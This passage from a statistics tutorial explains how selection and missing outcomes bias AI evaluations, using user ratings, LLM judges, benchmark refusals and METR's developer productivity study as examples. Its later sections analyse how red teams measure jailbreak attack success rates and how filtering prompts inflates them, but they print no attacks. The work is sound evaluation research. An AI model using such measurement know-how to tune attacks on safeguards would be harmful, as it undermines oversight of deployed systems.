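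The formula works for the thorough B because switching from A to B raises the chance of investigation by 10 points for failures and successes alike, so the extra investigations are like a random draw from all transcripts. More generally, the formula requires that nothing the reviewers notice but the data do not record is related both to failure and to how much the choice of reviewer affects the chance of investigation. Chen, Li and Mao prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the formula, but consider it too strong for many applications. Reviewers who differ in skill would violate it, though the bounds would still contain the true rate.

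Chen, Li and Mao tested both approaches on 10,459 loan applications with known repayment records, hiding the outcomes that ten simulated loan officers would not have observed. Classifiers trained using the bounds were more accurate than those trained using the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held by construction. The researchers suggest that the ratio of covariances is hard to estimate. The test measured classification accuracy, so an evaluator cannot learn from it how wide the bounds on an average failure rate would be.

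Different reviewers also reveal nothing about cases that all of them skip. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire defendants whose charge may make them ineligible for bail whichever judge they get. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest accepting the experts' implied prediction where they consistently agree. For AI transcripts, that would mean counting as a success every transcript that no reviewer would investigate, which would hide any failure that looks harmless at first glance.

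### An LLM judge as a shadow variable

*Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) illustrates shadow variables with a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers did not return their assessments, but every child had a report from a parent. The parent's report was probably related to the teacher's assessment but, given that assessment, was unlikely to affect whether the teacher returned it.

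An LLM judge can play the parent's part because it can grade every conversation, rated or not. Suppose the judge flags 70 of the 100 rated failures, 18 of the 180 rated successes and 1,600 of all 10,000 conversations. Its hit rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. If both rates also hold for unrated conversations, a failure rate of θ implies

0.16 = 0.70θ + 0.10(1 − θ),

so θ = (0.16 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 10%, the true rate. There are now five unknowns (the failure rate, two rating rates and the judge's two rates), and the data supply five numbers. Miao and colleagues show that a shadow variable always identifies the full distribution when it and the outcome are both yes-or-no.

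Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting for imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges, measuring the judge's accuracy on a calibration set with known labels. Here, the rated conversations are the calibration set. Failures are greatly overrepresented among them, but this doesn't bias the correction, because the hit rate uses only failures and the false-alarm rate uses only successes.

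Treating the judge's flag as an ordinary recorded feature gives a very different answer. Of the 88 rated conversations that the judge flagged, 70 failed, as did 30 of the 192 it did not flag. Weighting these failure rates by the shares of all conversations that were flagged and unflagged gives 0.16 × 79.5% + 0.84 × 15.6% = 25.9%. This calculation assumes that flagged conversations fail equally often whether or not users rate them, whereas the shadow-variable calculation assumes that the judge flags failures equally often whether or not users rate them. If users are more likely to rate failures because they are failures, only the shadow-variable assumption can be right.

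The estimate is still imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 3% to 17%, mainly because the false-alarm rate comes from only 180 successes. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the effect of an error in the judge's assumed accuracy is inversely proportional to the gap between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. That gap is 60 points here, so a one-point error in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate by 1.5 points. With a 20-point gap, the same error would move it by 4.5 points.

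### If unrated failures are harder to detect

Users may be more likely to rate a glaring failure than a subtle one, and a judge may be more likely to catch it. Suppose the judge still catches 70% of rated failures but only half of the unrated ones. It flags 1,512 of the 9,720 unrated conversations. If F of them are failures and the false-alarm rate is still 10%, then

0.50F + 0.10(9,720 − F) = 1,512,

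which gives F = 1,350. Adding the 100 rated failures makes 1,450, a failure rate of 14.5%. The counts are exactly those that gave 10% before, so the operator could not tell from them which is right.

False alarms affect the estimate even more, because most conversations are successes. If the judge catches 70% of all failures but wrongly flags 12% of unrated successes instead of 10%, the same counts imply a failure rate of 7.0%.

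The operator can't check the assumption by comparing how often users rate flagged and unflagged conversations. Users rate 5.5% of flagged conversations and 2.3% of unflagged ones, but this difference appears even when the assumption holds, because flagged conversations contain more failures and users rate failures more often. The assumption is about conversations with the same outcome, and the outcome is missing for almost all of them.

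### Bounds from a weak shadow variable

Outcomes often have more than two values. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) use an LLM's output to calculate bounds on the average when the output can't identify it exactly. They call the output a weak shadow variable. It must still be independent of whether the customer leaves a rating, given the true rating and the recorded features, but it need not be accurate or unbiased. Random noise would qualify, though it would not narrow the bounds.

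The method gives each rated conversation a weight, the number of conversations it represents. Conversations with the same rating and recorded features share a weight, which must be at least 1 because each represents at least itself. For each value of the judge's output, the weighted count of rated conversations must match the number of all conversations with that output. In the two-outcome example, with weight a for failures and b for successes, these constraints are

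70a + 18b = 1,600 flagged conversations

30a + 162b = 8,400 unflagged conversations.

The only solution is a = 10 and b = 50, which again gives 1,000 failures.

Now suppose that 30 of the 180 good ratings were really "partly helpful" and the other 150 "helpful". The judge flags 70 of the 100 bad conversations, 12 of the 30 partly helpful ones, 6 of the 150 helpful ones and 2,140 overall. There are three weights but only two equations:

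70a + 12b + 6c = 2,140

30a + 18b + 144c = 7,860.

Many sets of weights satisfy the two equations. Two linear programs find the sets with the fewest failures (a = 1, b = 155, c = 35) and the most (a = 26.2, b = 1, c = 49). The failure rate is between 1% and 26.2%, whereas without the judge it could be as high as 98.2%. A judge that gave three different grades could add a third equation, which might determine the rate exactly.

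Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested the method on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. To decide which ratings to hide, they had language models play customers with assigned personalities and estimate their chance of leaving a rating. They then prompted language models to grade the dialogues in various ways. On average, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the mean rating narrowed from 2.05 points to 0.23, and the midpoint was off by 0.06.

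The midpoint was less accurate in one of the paper's simulations, where the bounds were 3.893 and 4.132 and the true average was 3.900. The assumptions don't make the midpoint more likely than any other value in the range, so an evaluator should report the whole range.

The narrow bounds are useful only if the LLM's output satisfies the independence condition. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong checked this by comparing dialogues with the same true rating but different LLM grades. For every prompt, the average difference in the chance of a response was below 4.5 percentage points. That is fairly small in their test, where the width of the original bounds implies that about half of the customers responded, but it would be large for a chatbot whose users rate 2.8% of conversations. In the 14.5% scenario above, users rate 9.4% of the failures that the judge catches and 4.3% of those it misses, a difference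 of only about 5 points. The test also used customers simulated by language models, so it can't show that real customers' decisions satisfy the condition.

The method lets the analyst allow for violations by setting a sensitivity parameter, which limits how far the odds of a missing rating may vary with the judge's output among conversations with the same outcome. To include the 14.5% scenario, the limit must let those odds differ from their average by a factor of 5/3. Allowing the same factor for successes, and in both directions, gives a failure rate anywhere from 1% to 22%. This range is much narrower than the one without a judge, but still too wide for an operator to tell a good chatbot from a poor one.

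### When the judge's score decided what was reviewed

An evaluator's choice of prompt can make the independence condition more plausible. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong advise asking the judge about the task, such as whether the customer's problem was solved, and leaving out the customer's history and personality. Those details may improve the judge's predictions, but they may also affect who leaves a rating. In their tests, prompts written from a neutral auditor's viewpoint gave narrower bounds than prompts that imitated the customer.

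Changing the judge's prompt cannot make the condition hold if the judge's score determined which outcomes were observed. Suppose staff review half of the conversations that the judge flags and 5% of the rest. They find 365 failures, 350 of them flagged, and 855 successes, 450 of them flagged. The judge's hit rate appears to be 96% and its false-alarm rate 53%, when the true rates are 70% and 10%. The shadow-variable formula then gives a failure rate of −85%.

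Inverse probability weighting works here instead, because the data are missing at random (MAR) given the judge's flag and the company knows the review rates, which it set itself. Each of the 350 flagged failures counts twice and each of the 15 unflagged ones counts 20 times, for a total of 1,000. If staff had reviewed only flagged conversations, neither method would work, because failures that the judge missed would have had no chance of review.

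A different variable might serve as the shadow variable, but Bücker (2026) explains in *The price of a weak shadow variable* why one may be hard to find. Suppose a selection system scores cases by how well their features predict the outcome, and a higher score always raises the chance of selection. Any feature that improves the score then affects selection, so it can't satisfy the independence condition. A good monitor is therefore most likely to have already used the features that best predict failure. A second LLM judge has a similar problem if it reacts to the same cues as the first.

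Bücker found no usable shadow variable in two sets of loan data. In the first, a German bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. An earlier analysis that Bücker co-wrote used months at the current address as the shadow variable because it was the feature least related to acceptance, but it was also almost unrelated to default. The resulting estimate of how strongly the bank favoured good borrowers was extremely uncertain, with a rough 95% range of 1.6 to about 630,000 for the odds ratio. In the second dataset, 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, all six features failed the independence condition.

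Correcting with a weak shadow variable can produce larger errors than ignoring the missing data. In one of Bücker's simulations, with 500 units and a barely relevant shadow variable, one correction had a median error of 0.73, compared with 0.50 without correction. Bücker suggests looking for features that predict the outcome in a form the selection system could not use. For example, a monitor that adds up separate scores for each message might miss contradictions between messages. A measure of those contradictions could serve as a shadow variable, but only if it is unrelated to the monitor's score among conversations with the same outcome.

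## How much can be concluded without knowing the selection process?

An evaluator who does not know the selection process can still find a range that must contain the estimand. Assuming a limit on how strongly selection depends on the outcome narrows the range. This method needs no excluded variable or LLM judge, so it remains available when the corrections in the last two sections fail. In the ratings example, where users rated 100 of 10,000 conversations bad and 180 good, the failure rate must lie between 1% and 98.2%. If users rate failures between one and ten times as often as successes, the rate lies between 5.3% and 35.7%.

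### Worst-case bounds

The average over all units combines an observed part and an unobserved part:

E[Y] = P(R = 1) × E[Y | R = 1] + P(R = 0) × E[Y | R = 0].

The operator knows every term on the right-hand side except E[Y | R = 0], the failure rate among unrated conversations. The overall failure rate is 0.028 × 35.7% = 1% if none of the unrated conversations failed, and 1% + 97.2% = 98.2% if all of them did. The economist Charles Manski developed these worst-case bounds in a series of papers that began in 1989. They assume only that the recorded ratings are accurate.

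The range is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing, here 97.2 percentage points. Collecting more ratings doesn't narrow it if the same share of conversations stays unrated. Splitting the conversations by topic doesn't help either, because the bounds within each topic are as wide as that topic's unrated share, and they average to the same 1% and 98.2%.

For a score between 0 and 100, the evaluator can bound the average by filling in every missing score with 0 and then with 100. Some outcomes, such as the time a task takes, have no maximum, so their averages have no worst-case upper bound if even one value is missing.

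Even very wide bounds can settle some questions. An operator that promised a failure rate below 0.5% has broken that promise, because the 100 known failures alone make up 1% of conversations. Worst-case bounds are much more useful when only a few outcomes are missing, as can happen when a model refuses some benchmark questions.

### A limit on how much more often users rate failures

Let k be the rate at which users rate failures divided by the rate at which they rate successes. If users rate a share a of successes, they rate a share ka of failures. The 100 bad ratings then represent 100/(ka) failures, and the 180 good ratings represent 180/a successes. The unknown a cancels, so the failure rate is

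(100/k) / (100/k + 180).

| k | Failure rate | Share of failures rated | Share of successes rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 19% | 1.9% |

The true value of k is 5, but the ratings provide no evidence for that row over the others, because selection on the outcome can't be tested here. k is a sensitivity parameter, which the analyst sets instead of estimating. The last two columns can help the analyst choose it, because an operator may doubt that users rate nearly a fifth of all failures.

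If we assume only that users rate failures at least as often as successes, the upper bound falls from 98.2% to 35.7%. The assumption is plausible for a complaint button, but it would fail if most people who got a bad answer closed the window without rating it.

The formula doesn't use the number of unrated conversations, so it also works for truncated data. An operator that had stored only the 280 rated conversations could calculate the same failure rate for each k. But it couldn't calculate the two columns of rating rates, which are needed to limit how extreme k could be. With the full record, k can't exceed 55, where users would have rated every failure, or fall below about 0.01, where they would have rated every success. These two limits give the same worst-case bounds as before.

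Sampling error adds to the uncertainty from not knowing k. At k = 5, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 8% to 12%. If the operator considers any k from 2 to 10 possible, the estimates run from 5.3% to 21.7%, and including sampling error at both ends widens that range to roughly 4% to 26%.

### Where a conclusion flips

Often the operator needs to know only which side of a threshold the failure rate is on. The formula for k is simpler in terms of odds (failures divided by successes), because the true odds are the observed odds divided by k. The value of k at which the failure rate reaches a threshold c is therefore

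k = (100/180) / (c/(1 − c)).

Suppose the operator has promised a failure rate below 15%. Based on the raw ratings, the operator seems to have broken that promise. But if users rate failures more than about 3.1 times as often as they rate successes (k > 3.1), it has probably kept it. For this conclusion to hold after allowing for sampling error, k would have to be about 4. Readers who disagree with the operator about k can compare their own guesses with these thresholds.

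*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) calls this kind of tipping point a breakdown level. It studies personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, which could observe defaults only on the loans it made. In an analysis that ignored selection, the bank's credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The paper then calculates how much funded and unfunded applicants would have to differ for this gap in accuracy to disappear.

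The operator can rank two versions of the chatbot without knowing k, even if k is large, but must have reason to think that k is nearly the same for both. Suppose a second version receives 80 bad ratings and 200 good ones, a raw failure rate of 28.6% compared with 35.7% for the first. If k is the same for both versions, dividing both odds by it doesn't change which is higher. At k = 5, the rates are 7.4% for the second version and 10% for the first. The first version's observed odds of failure are 1.39 times the second's, so the order flips only if k for the first version is more than 1.39 times k for the second. That could happen if, for example, the second version came with a new rating button that more satisfied users noticed.

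### Limits on outcomes and limits on odds

An evaluator may know more about the unselected units than about why they went unselected. Rambachan and colleagues therefore limit the gap between the two groups' outcomes. Let δ(X) be the failure rate among unselected units with features X minus the rate among selected ones. Then

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) + P(R = 0 | X) × δ(X).

Setting δ to zero is the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption, and letting it take any possible value gives Manski's bounds. The analyst chooses an assumption between these two, for example that the failure rate among unselected cases lies between two multiples of the rate among selected cases. If unrated conversations fail at least a fifth as often as rated ones, and no more often, the chatbot's failure rate is between 7.9% and 35.7%. Bounds from instruments and proxy outcomes can take the same form.

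Rambachan and colleagues prefer to assume limits on outcomes when people did the selecting, because it is hard to say how a judge's or doctor's private information affected their choices. Selection may also involve several decisions, as when a bank offers a loan and the applicant then accepts or declines it. An AI company has a similar chain if a monitor flags a conversation and a reviewer then decides whether to open it. The company may not know k for the whole chain, but it may know from an old audit that unopened conversations failed about a third as often as opened ones.

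The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, is closer to inverse probability weighting. The analyst estimates each unit's odds of selection from its recorded features, then assumes that knowing the outcome too would change those odds by at most a factor of Λ:

1/Λ ≤ odds(R = 1 | X, Y) / odds(R = 1 | X) ≤ Λ.

This method suits an evaluator who has already built weights from many features and wants to know how much errors in those weights could affect the result. It also works for continuous outcomes, which don't have a single pair of rating rates to divide.

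In the ratings example with no features, Λ = 2 allows failure rates from 18% to 67%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. Users' odds of rating a failure are 0.111, about 3.9 times their odds of rating any conversation (0.0288), so Λ must be at least 3.9 for the range to include the true rate. The range is then 10% to 82%. It is this wide partly because Λ limits the strength of selection but not its direction. Assuming also that users rate failures at least as often as successes would lower the upper limit to 35.7%.

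The limit on odds also implies a limit on outcomes. By Bayes' rule, the failure rate among unrated conversations equals the rate among rated ones divided by the odds ratio for failures, here 35.7%/3.86 = 9.3%. Rambachan and colleagues use this relationship to translate Tan's model and two similar ones into their own framework. An evaluator can therefore state the assumption in whichever form is easier to judge, then convert it to the other.

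### Is the choice of k arbitrary?

One objection is that anyone can get the answer they want by choosing k. For example, an operator that wants to report a failure rate near 5% can assume k = 10 and call the result a correction.

This is a good reason to report a range or the flipping point instead of an estimate at one chosen k. Going back to the raw average would not avoid choosing a value, because the raw average assumes k = 1, which for user ratings is probably less plausible than many other values.

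A more ambitious reply is to compare the sensitivity parameter with the effect of something the analyst can observe. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) does this for Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. The paper examines whether American patients who would have died without the drug were equally likely to get it whatever their race. Nobody can observe which treated patients would have died untreated, but records from before the drug became available show how risk depends on features such as age and illness.

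Byun and colleagues' parameter γ limits the ratio between the treatment rate for patients who would survive untreated and the rate for similar patients who would die untreated. It plays the same role as k, or its inverse, but for treatment instead of ratings. With no limit on this ratio, the bounds were uninformative because deaths were rare. With a limit of 1.11, the highest possible treatment rate for Black patients who would otherwise die was still below the lowest possible rate for White patients. The gap between Black and Asian patients persisted up to a limit of 1.21.

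To judge whether 1.11 was large, Byun and colleagues removed diabetes from the recorded features and measured how much this changed each patient's predicted chance of treatment. The largest change for any patient was a ratio of 1.09. They concluded that an unrecorded factor would need to affect treatment more than diabetes did to explain the disparity.

The margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is small, and the comparison cannot rule out a stronger unrecorded factor. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks could easily influence treatment more than a diagnosis of diabetes. The bounds also contained the true rates when Byun and colleagues tested them on partly simulated data, but for that test they set γ to the value they had used to generate the data.

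In the ratings example, the same kind of benchmark would mislead the operator. Users rated 4.4% of coding conversations and 2.4% of the others, a ratio of 1.8. If the operator assumed that the outcome affects whether users rate a conversation no more than topic does, it would limit k to between 1 and 1.8 and report a failure rate between 23.3% and 35.7%, when the true rate is 10%. Topic is a poor benchmark because users have no reason to rate a conversation for being about coding, whereas a failure gives them a direct reason to complain.

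A better benchmark would be k itself, measured where both ratings and outcomes are known. For example, an operator might have graded every conversation in a pilot and found that users rated failures four to six times as often as successes. That would give a failure rate between 8.5% and 12.2%, provided that users of the full service behave like those in the pilot. The human preference data used to train language models has similar gaps, and Frauen and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis and bounds as tools for research on it. Measuring selection in a few such datasets would give later analysts a better benchmark than diabetes or topic.

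### When a model refuses to answer

Worst-case bounds are more informative when the missing data are refusals, since models usually answer most questions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict when the wording of their instructions changes. One task asked each judge which of two passages better answered a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 about 5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 none.

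Bellibatlu and colleagues' main score is the share of pairs on which a judge gives the same verdict under both wordings. They leave out pairs with a refusal, because a judge that refuses has not given a conflicting verdict. But a change of wording can cause a refusal, and when it does, leaving out the pair selects on an effect of the change the benchmark is testing.

They therefore also report worst-case bounds. For Sonnet, refusals left 130 of the 500 pairs unresolved. Counting them all as disagreements gives a consistency score of 48.6%, and counting them all as agreements gives 74.6%. As in the ratings example, the gap between the two scores, 26 points, equals the share of pairs left unresolved. Responses that the software could not read are separate from these refusals, and both scores count them as disagreements.

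Bellibatlu and colleagues also compared the three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all of them had answered under both wordings. The estimates barely changed. This is reassuring about comparisons among answered items, but it adds no information about the items Sonnet refused.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* instead estimates models' abilities from their right and wrong answers, and uses simulated data to test how well the method handles missing answers. One simulation treats refusals as missing completely at random (MCAR), the doubtful assumption mentioned in the first section. Another deletes every wrong answer to some randomly chosen questions, partly to imitate questions that trigger safety mechanisms, so those answers are missing not at random (MNAR).

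The method still ranked the simulated models accurately in the MNAR test. But the rule deleted wrong answers to the same questions for every model, which is like giving every chatbot in a comparison the same k. Real models differ in what they refuse, as the three Claude judges did. The ranking may not stay accurate under a rule that removes a quarter of one model's answers and none of another's.

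The choice matters even with modest refusal rates. In the earlier example, a model declined 100 of 500 benchmark questions and answered 320 of the other 400 correctly. If the estimand is how often it would be right if it always answered, MCAR gives 80% and the worst-case bounds are 64% and 84%. Suppose a second model answers all 500 questions and gets 75% right. Under MCAR the first model is better, but under the bounds either could be. The second model is better if the first would have answered fewer than 55 of its 100 declined questions correctly. An evaluator who knows the subject may be able to judge whether that is likely, but the MCAR figure alone doesn't show that the ranking depends on it.

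### Developers who would not work without AI

An experiment on developers' productivity shows why the stage at which data go missing matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began the experiment in August 2025 to learn how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). It recruited 57 developers, 10 of them from an earlier study, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The developers chose tasks from their own projects and submitted them in advance. METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task, and the developers recorded how long the task took.

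| Study | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later results an unreliable measure of the speedup. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. When METR surveyed those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

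Developers withheld some tasks, and METR has no list of them, so the data are truncated. These tasks went missing before the random assignment, so their absence does not make the two groups of submitted tasks differ. If nothing else had gone wrong, the experiment would give a fair estimate for submitted tasks but no direct evidence about the withheld ones.

A limit on the gap in average saving between submitted and withheld tasks suits this problem. The average saving over all tasks weights each group's average by its share of tasks, but the withheld group's share and average are both unknown. The survey figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks. It doesn't give the share of tasks withheld, because a developer who withheld one task in twenty counts the same as one who withheld half.

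*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data and estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample. If that is the average time saved on submitted tasks, and half of all tasks were withheld, AI would have to save 34% of the time on the withheld tasks for the average over all tasks to reach 20%. If a fifth were withheld, it would have to save 76%. If a tenth were withheld, a 20% average would be impossible, because AI would have to save more than 100% of the time on those tasks.

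TFD made a rough adjustment that also gave 20%. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their speedups were near the top of those in the sample. TFD chose values that leaned towards large speedups and did not present the result as a best guess. The adjustment could still be too small, since tasks that developers withheld because AI would help so much may have had larger speedups than any they submitted.

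The direction of the bias is easier to establish than its size. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup, which holds if AI helps more with the missing tasks than with the observed ones. This assumes developers know where AI helps, but METR's earlier study found their estimates of their own speedups quite unreliable. TFD's analysis offers some evidence that they do know. Before the random assignment, developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. Where they expected AI to save at least an hour, the estimated speedup was 12%, compared with 5% for other tasks. However, TFD picked the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, partly because it made the difference larger, so the evidence is weak.

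For tasks that developers dropped after assignment, METR has a record of each task but no completion time, so the data are censored. These losses also harm the comparison more. If developers give up on slow tasks only when they can't use AI, the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer alike, even though the assignment was random.

The economist David Lee's trimming bounds give a range for an effect when the selection process is unknown. They assume that assignment affects dropout in only one direction, so that, for example, a developer who would finish a task without AI would also finish it with AI. The group with more finished tasks then includes some that would not have been finished under the other assignment. The analyst doesn't know which tasks these are, but can remove that number from either the top or the bottom of the group's outcome distribution to get the two extreme cases.

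METR does not report how many tasks developers dropped in each group, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose METR assigns 100 tasks to each group, and developers finish 90 with AI allowed and 72 without AI. The 72 tasks finished without AI take an average of 5 hours. With AI allowed, 18 tasks take 1 hour, 54 take 4 hours and 18 take 10 hours, for an average of 4.6 hours. Comparing the two averages gives a time saving of 8%.

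Because the assignment was random, about 72 of the 90 are tasks developers would have finished with or without AI, and they finished the other 18 only because they could use it.

| Tasks removed from the AI group | Average of the remaining 72 | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 90 kept) | 4.6 hours | 8% saving |
| The 18 longest | 3.25 hours | 35% saving |
| The 18 shortest | 5.5 hours | 10% slowdown |

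The effect of AI is therefore between a 35% time saving and a 10% slowdown. This range covers only tasks that developers would finish with or without AI. It leaves out the 18 tasks that depended on AI, which may be where AI saves the most time. Including them would require assuming a limit on how long they would have taken without AI, because completion time has no natural maximum.

An analyst with METR's data could narrow the bounds by trimming separately among tasks with similar predicted times. This is possible for dropped tasks, because developers made their predictions before the assignment, but not for tasks they never submitted. An analysis done one developer at a time would have to leave out the developer who finished nothing without AI, because that developer has no completion times without AI to compare.

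The one-direction assumption is plausible here but could fail if, for example, an AI agent did some tasks so badly that developers abandoned them. It is less plausible for randomly assigned reviewers. Rambachan and colleagues note that a decision-maker who selects more cases overall may still pass over some that a stricter colleague would select.

None of these bounds accounts for errors in the recorded times. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

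METR is considering several new designs. Giving developers a fixed set of tasks would stop them from withholding any, and shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more of them to finish. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but METR expects even more developers would refuse to take part.

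## What can be measured with test items, attack prompts or scores that were kept for their results?

A result used to decide whether to keep an item can't also be a fair measure of that item. Rerunning the kept items shows how those items behave, but learning about the whole pool also requires a record of the rejected items.

Suppose a red team writes 1,000 attack prompts. Unknown to the team, 900 of them succeed 2% of the time and the other 100 succeed 50% of the time. The team tries each prompt once and keeps the ones that work, about 18 of the weak prompts and 50 of the strong ones. If it then retries these 68 prompts, about 25 will succeed.

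| Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 100% (68 of 68, first try) | None, because the team kept only successes |
| 37% (25 of 68, on retry) | How often do the kept prompts work when someone reuses them on the same model? |
| 6.8% (68 of 1,000, first try) | How often does a prompt from the whole pool work on one try? |

The fall from 100% to 37% is an example of regression to the mean. Some of the prompts worked the first time by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the retry. If p is a prompt's own success rate, then p is also its chance of being kept, so the average retry rate among kept prompts is

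E[p²]/E[p] = E[p] + Var(p)/E[p].

If all the prompts were equally likely to work, the variance would be zero and the retry rate would fall to the pool's 6.8%. If every prompt either always worked or never did, the retry rate would stay at 100%.

Regression to the mean can make a useless safeguard look effective. If the developer installs a safeguard that does nothing and reruns the 68 prompts, the success rate still falls from 100% to 37%. To measure the safeguard's effect, the developer has to rerun the prompts with and without it.

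### If the team discarded the failed prompts

If the team saved only the 68 successful prompts, the data are truncated, and neither weighting nor the Heckman correction can recover the 6.8% success rate. Every recorded outcome is a success, so any weighted average of them is 100%. The Heckman correction requires data on the unselected prompts and variation in the recorded outcomes, and the team has neither.

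Retrying the kept prompts produces outcomes that vary, but the usual way to estimate propensities still needs the discarded prompts. The team can avoid this only if it knows exactly how it filtered and can still run the same model. A kept prompt with success rate p then represents 1/p prompts in the original pool. If the team retries each prompt until it works again, that takes 1/p tries on average, or about 50 for each of the 18 weak prompts and 2 for each of the 50 strong ones. The total is 18 × 50 + 50 × 2 = 1,000 tries, which matches the size of the pool, so the 68 kept prompts are 6.8% of it.

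This estimate is rough, since the total would often be off by 300 or more. It also misses prompts that never work. If the team had written another 1,000 such prompts, the true rate would be 3.4%, but the calculation would still give 6.8%. Saving a list of the failures would have been much easier than estimating how many there were.

A team that has only the successful attacks can still make the narrower claim that the model can fail in these ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept red-teaming as this kind of existence proof. Their objections are to comparing attack success rates.

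### Comparing attack success rates

Two success rates may measure different things even if no results were discarded. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the second generated a single final response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the gap doesn't show that the first method is better.

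The success rate of the red team's pool depends heavily on the number of tries. It is 6.8% with one try per prompt, but 67% of the prompts would work at least once in 50 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often simply repeating a request succeeds without any attack method. They took 160 requests from an earlier study and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, using a setting that makes its output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but they support the recommendation that new methods should have to beat simple repetition.

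The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Application* suggests reporting how success rates vary from prompt to prompt, because that distribution determines the overall success rate for any number of tries. A red team can estimate the distribution by recording how many tries and successes each prompt had, including prompts that never worked.

Errors in judging success can also bias a comparison between models. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models both comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge is 80% accurate for each model. The measured compliance rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more cases of compliance by the first and wrongly reports more by the second.

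Keeping only successes raises the share of false positives in the data. Suppose the red team's judge catches every real success but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The team would keep 68 prompts that worked and about 47 that didn't, so 41% of its collection would be false positives. Retrying the prompts won't remove a false positive if the judge makes the same mistake every time, so people have to read the responses.

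The filter also favours prompts that were never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that a published dataset listed as violating a company's policy on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Models readily answer acceptable requests, so a team that keeps the prompts that "worked" will collect many acceptable ones.

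### Questions that models got wrong

Benchmark builders often keep the questions that models fail, because models do so well on the rest. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that language models had scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, which left little room to measure improvement.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already found problems with this filter in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four language tests with each of 18 models, all small by current standards. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After the test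 was filtered with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45%. Guessing would score about a third.

The ranking of models changed with the choice of filtering model. Part of this was noise, since scores on the filtered MNLI questions were so close that a few answers could reorder the models. But the filtering model's own rank consistently suffered most. No model rose in rank on questions it was used to filter, and all but the weakest, which had little room to fall, dropped several places.

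Regression to the mean does not undo this unfairness. Suppose models A and B are equally good. Out of 1,000 questions, each model has 100 difficult ones that it gets wrong half the time, and it gets each of the other 900 wrong 2% of the time. Fifty of the difficult questions are the same for both models. The builder asks A every question once and keeps the 68 or so that it gets wrong. When both models then answer the kept questions, A gets 37% wrong and B gets 20% wrong.

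A builder can avoid this by filtering with a third model and leaving that model out of the comparison. The result is fair to A and B if the third model's weaknesses overlap equally with both models' weaknesses, which may not be true if A or B comes from the same company as the filter. Using several filtering models spreads the effect more evenly, but Phang and colleagues point out that it costs more and doesn't solve another problem.

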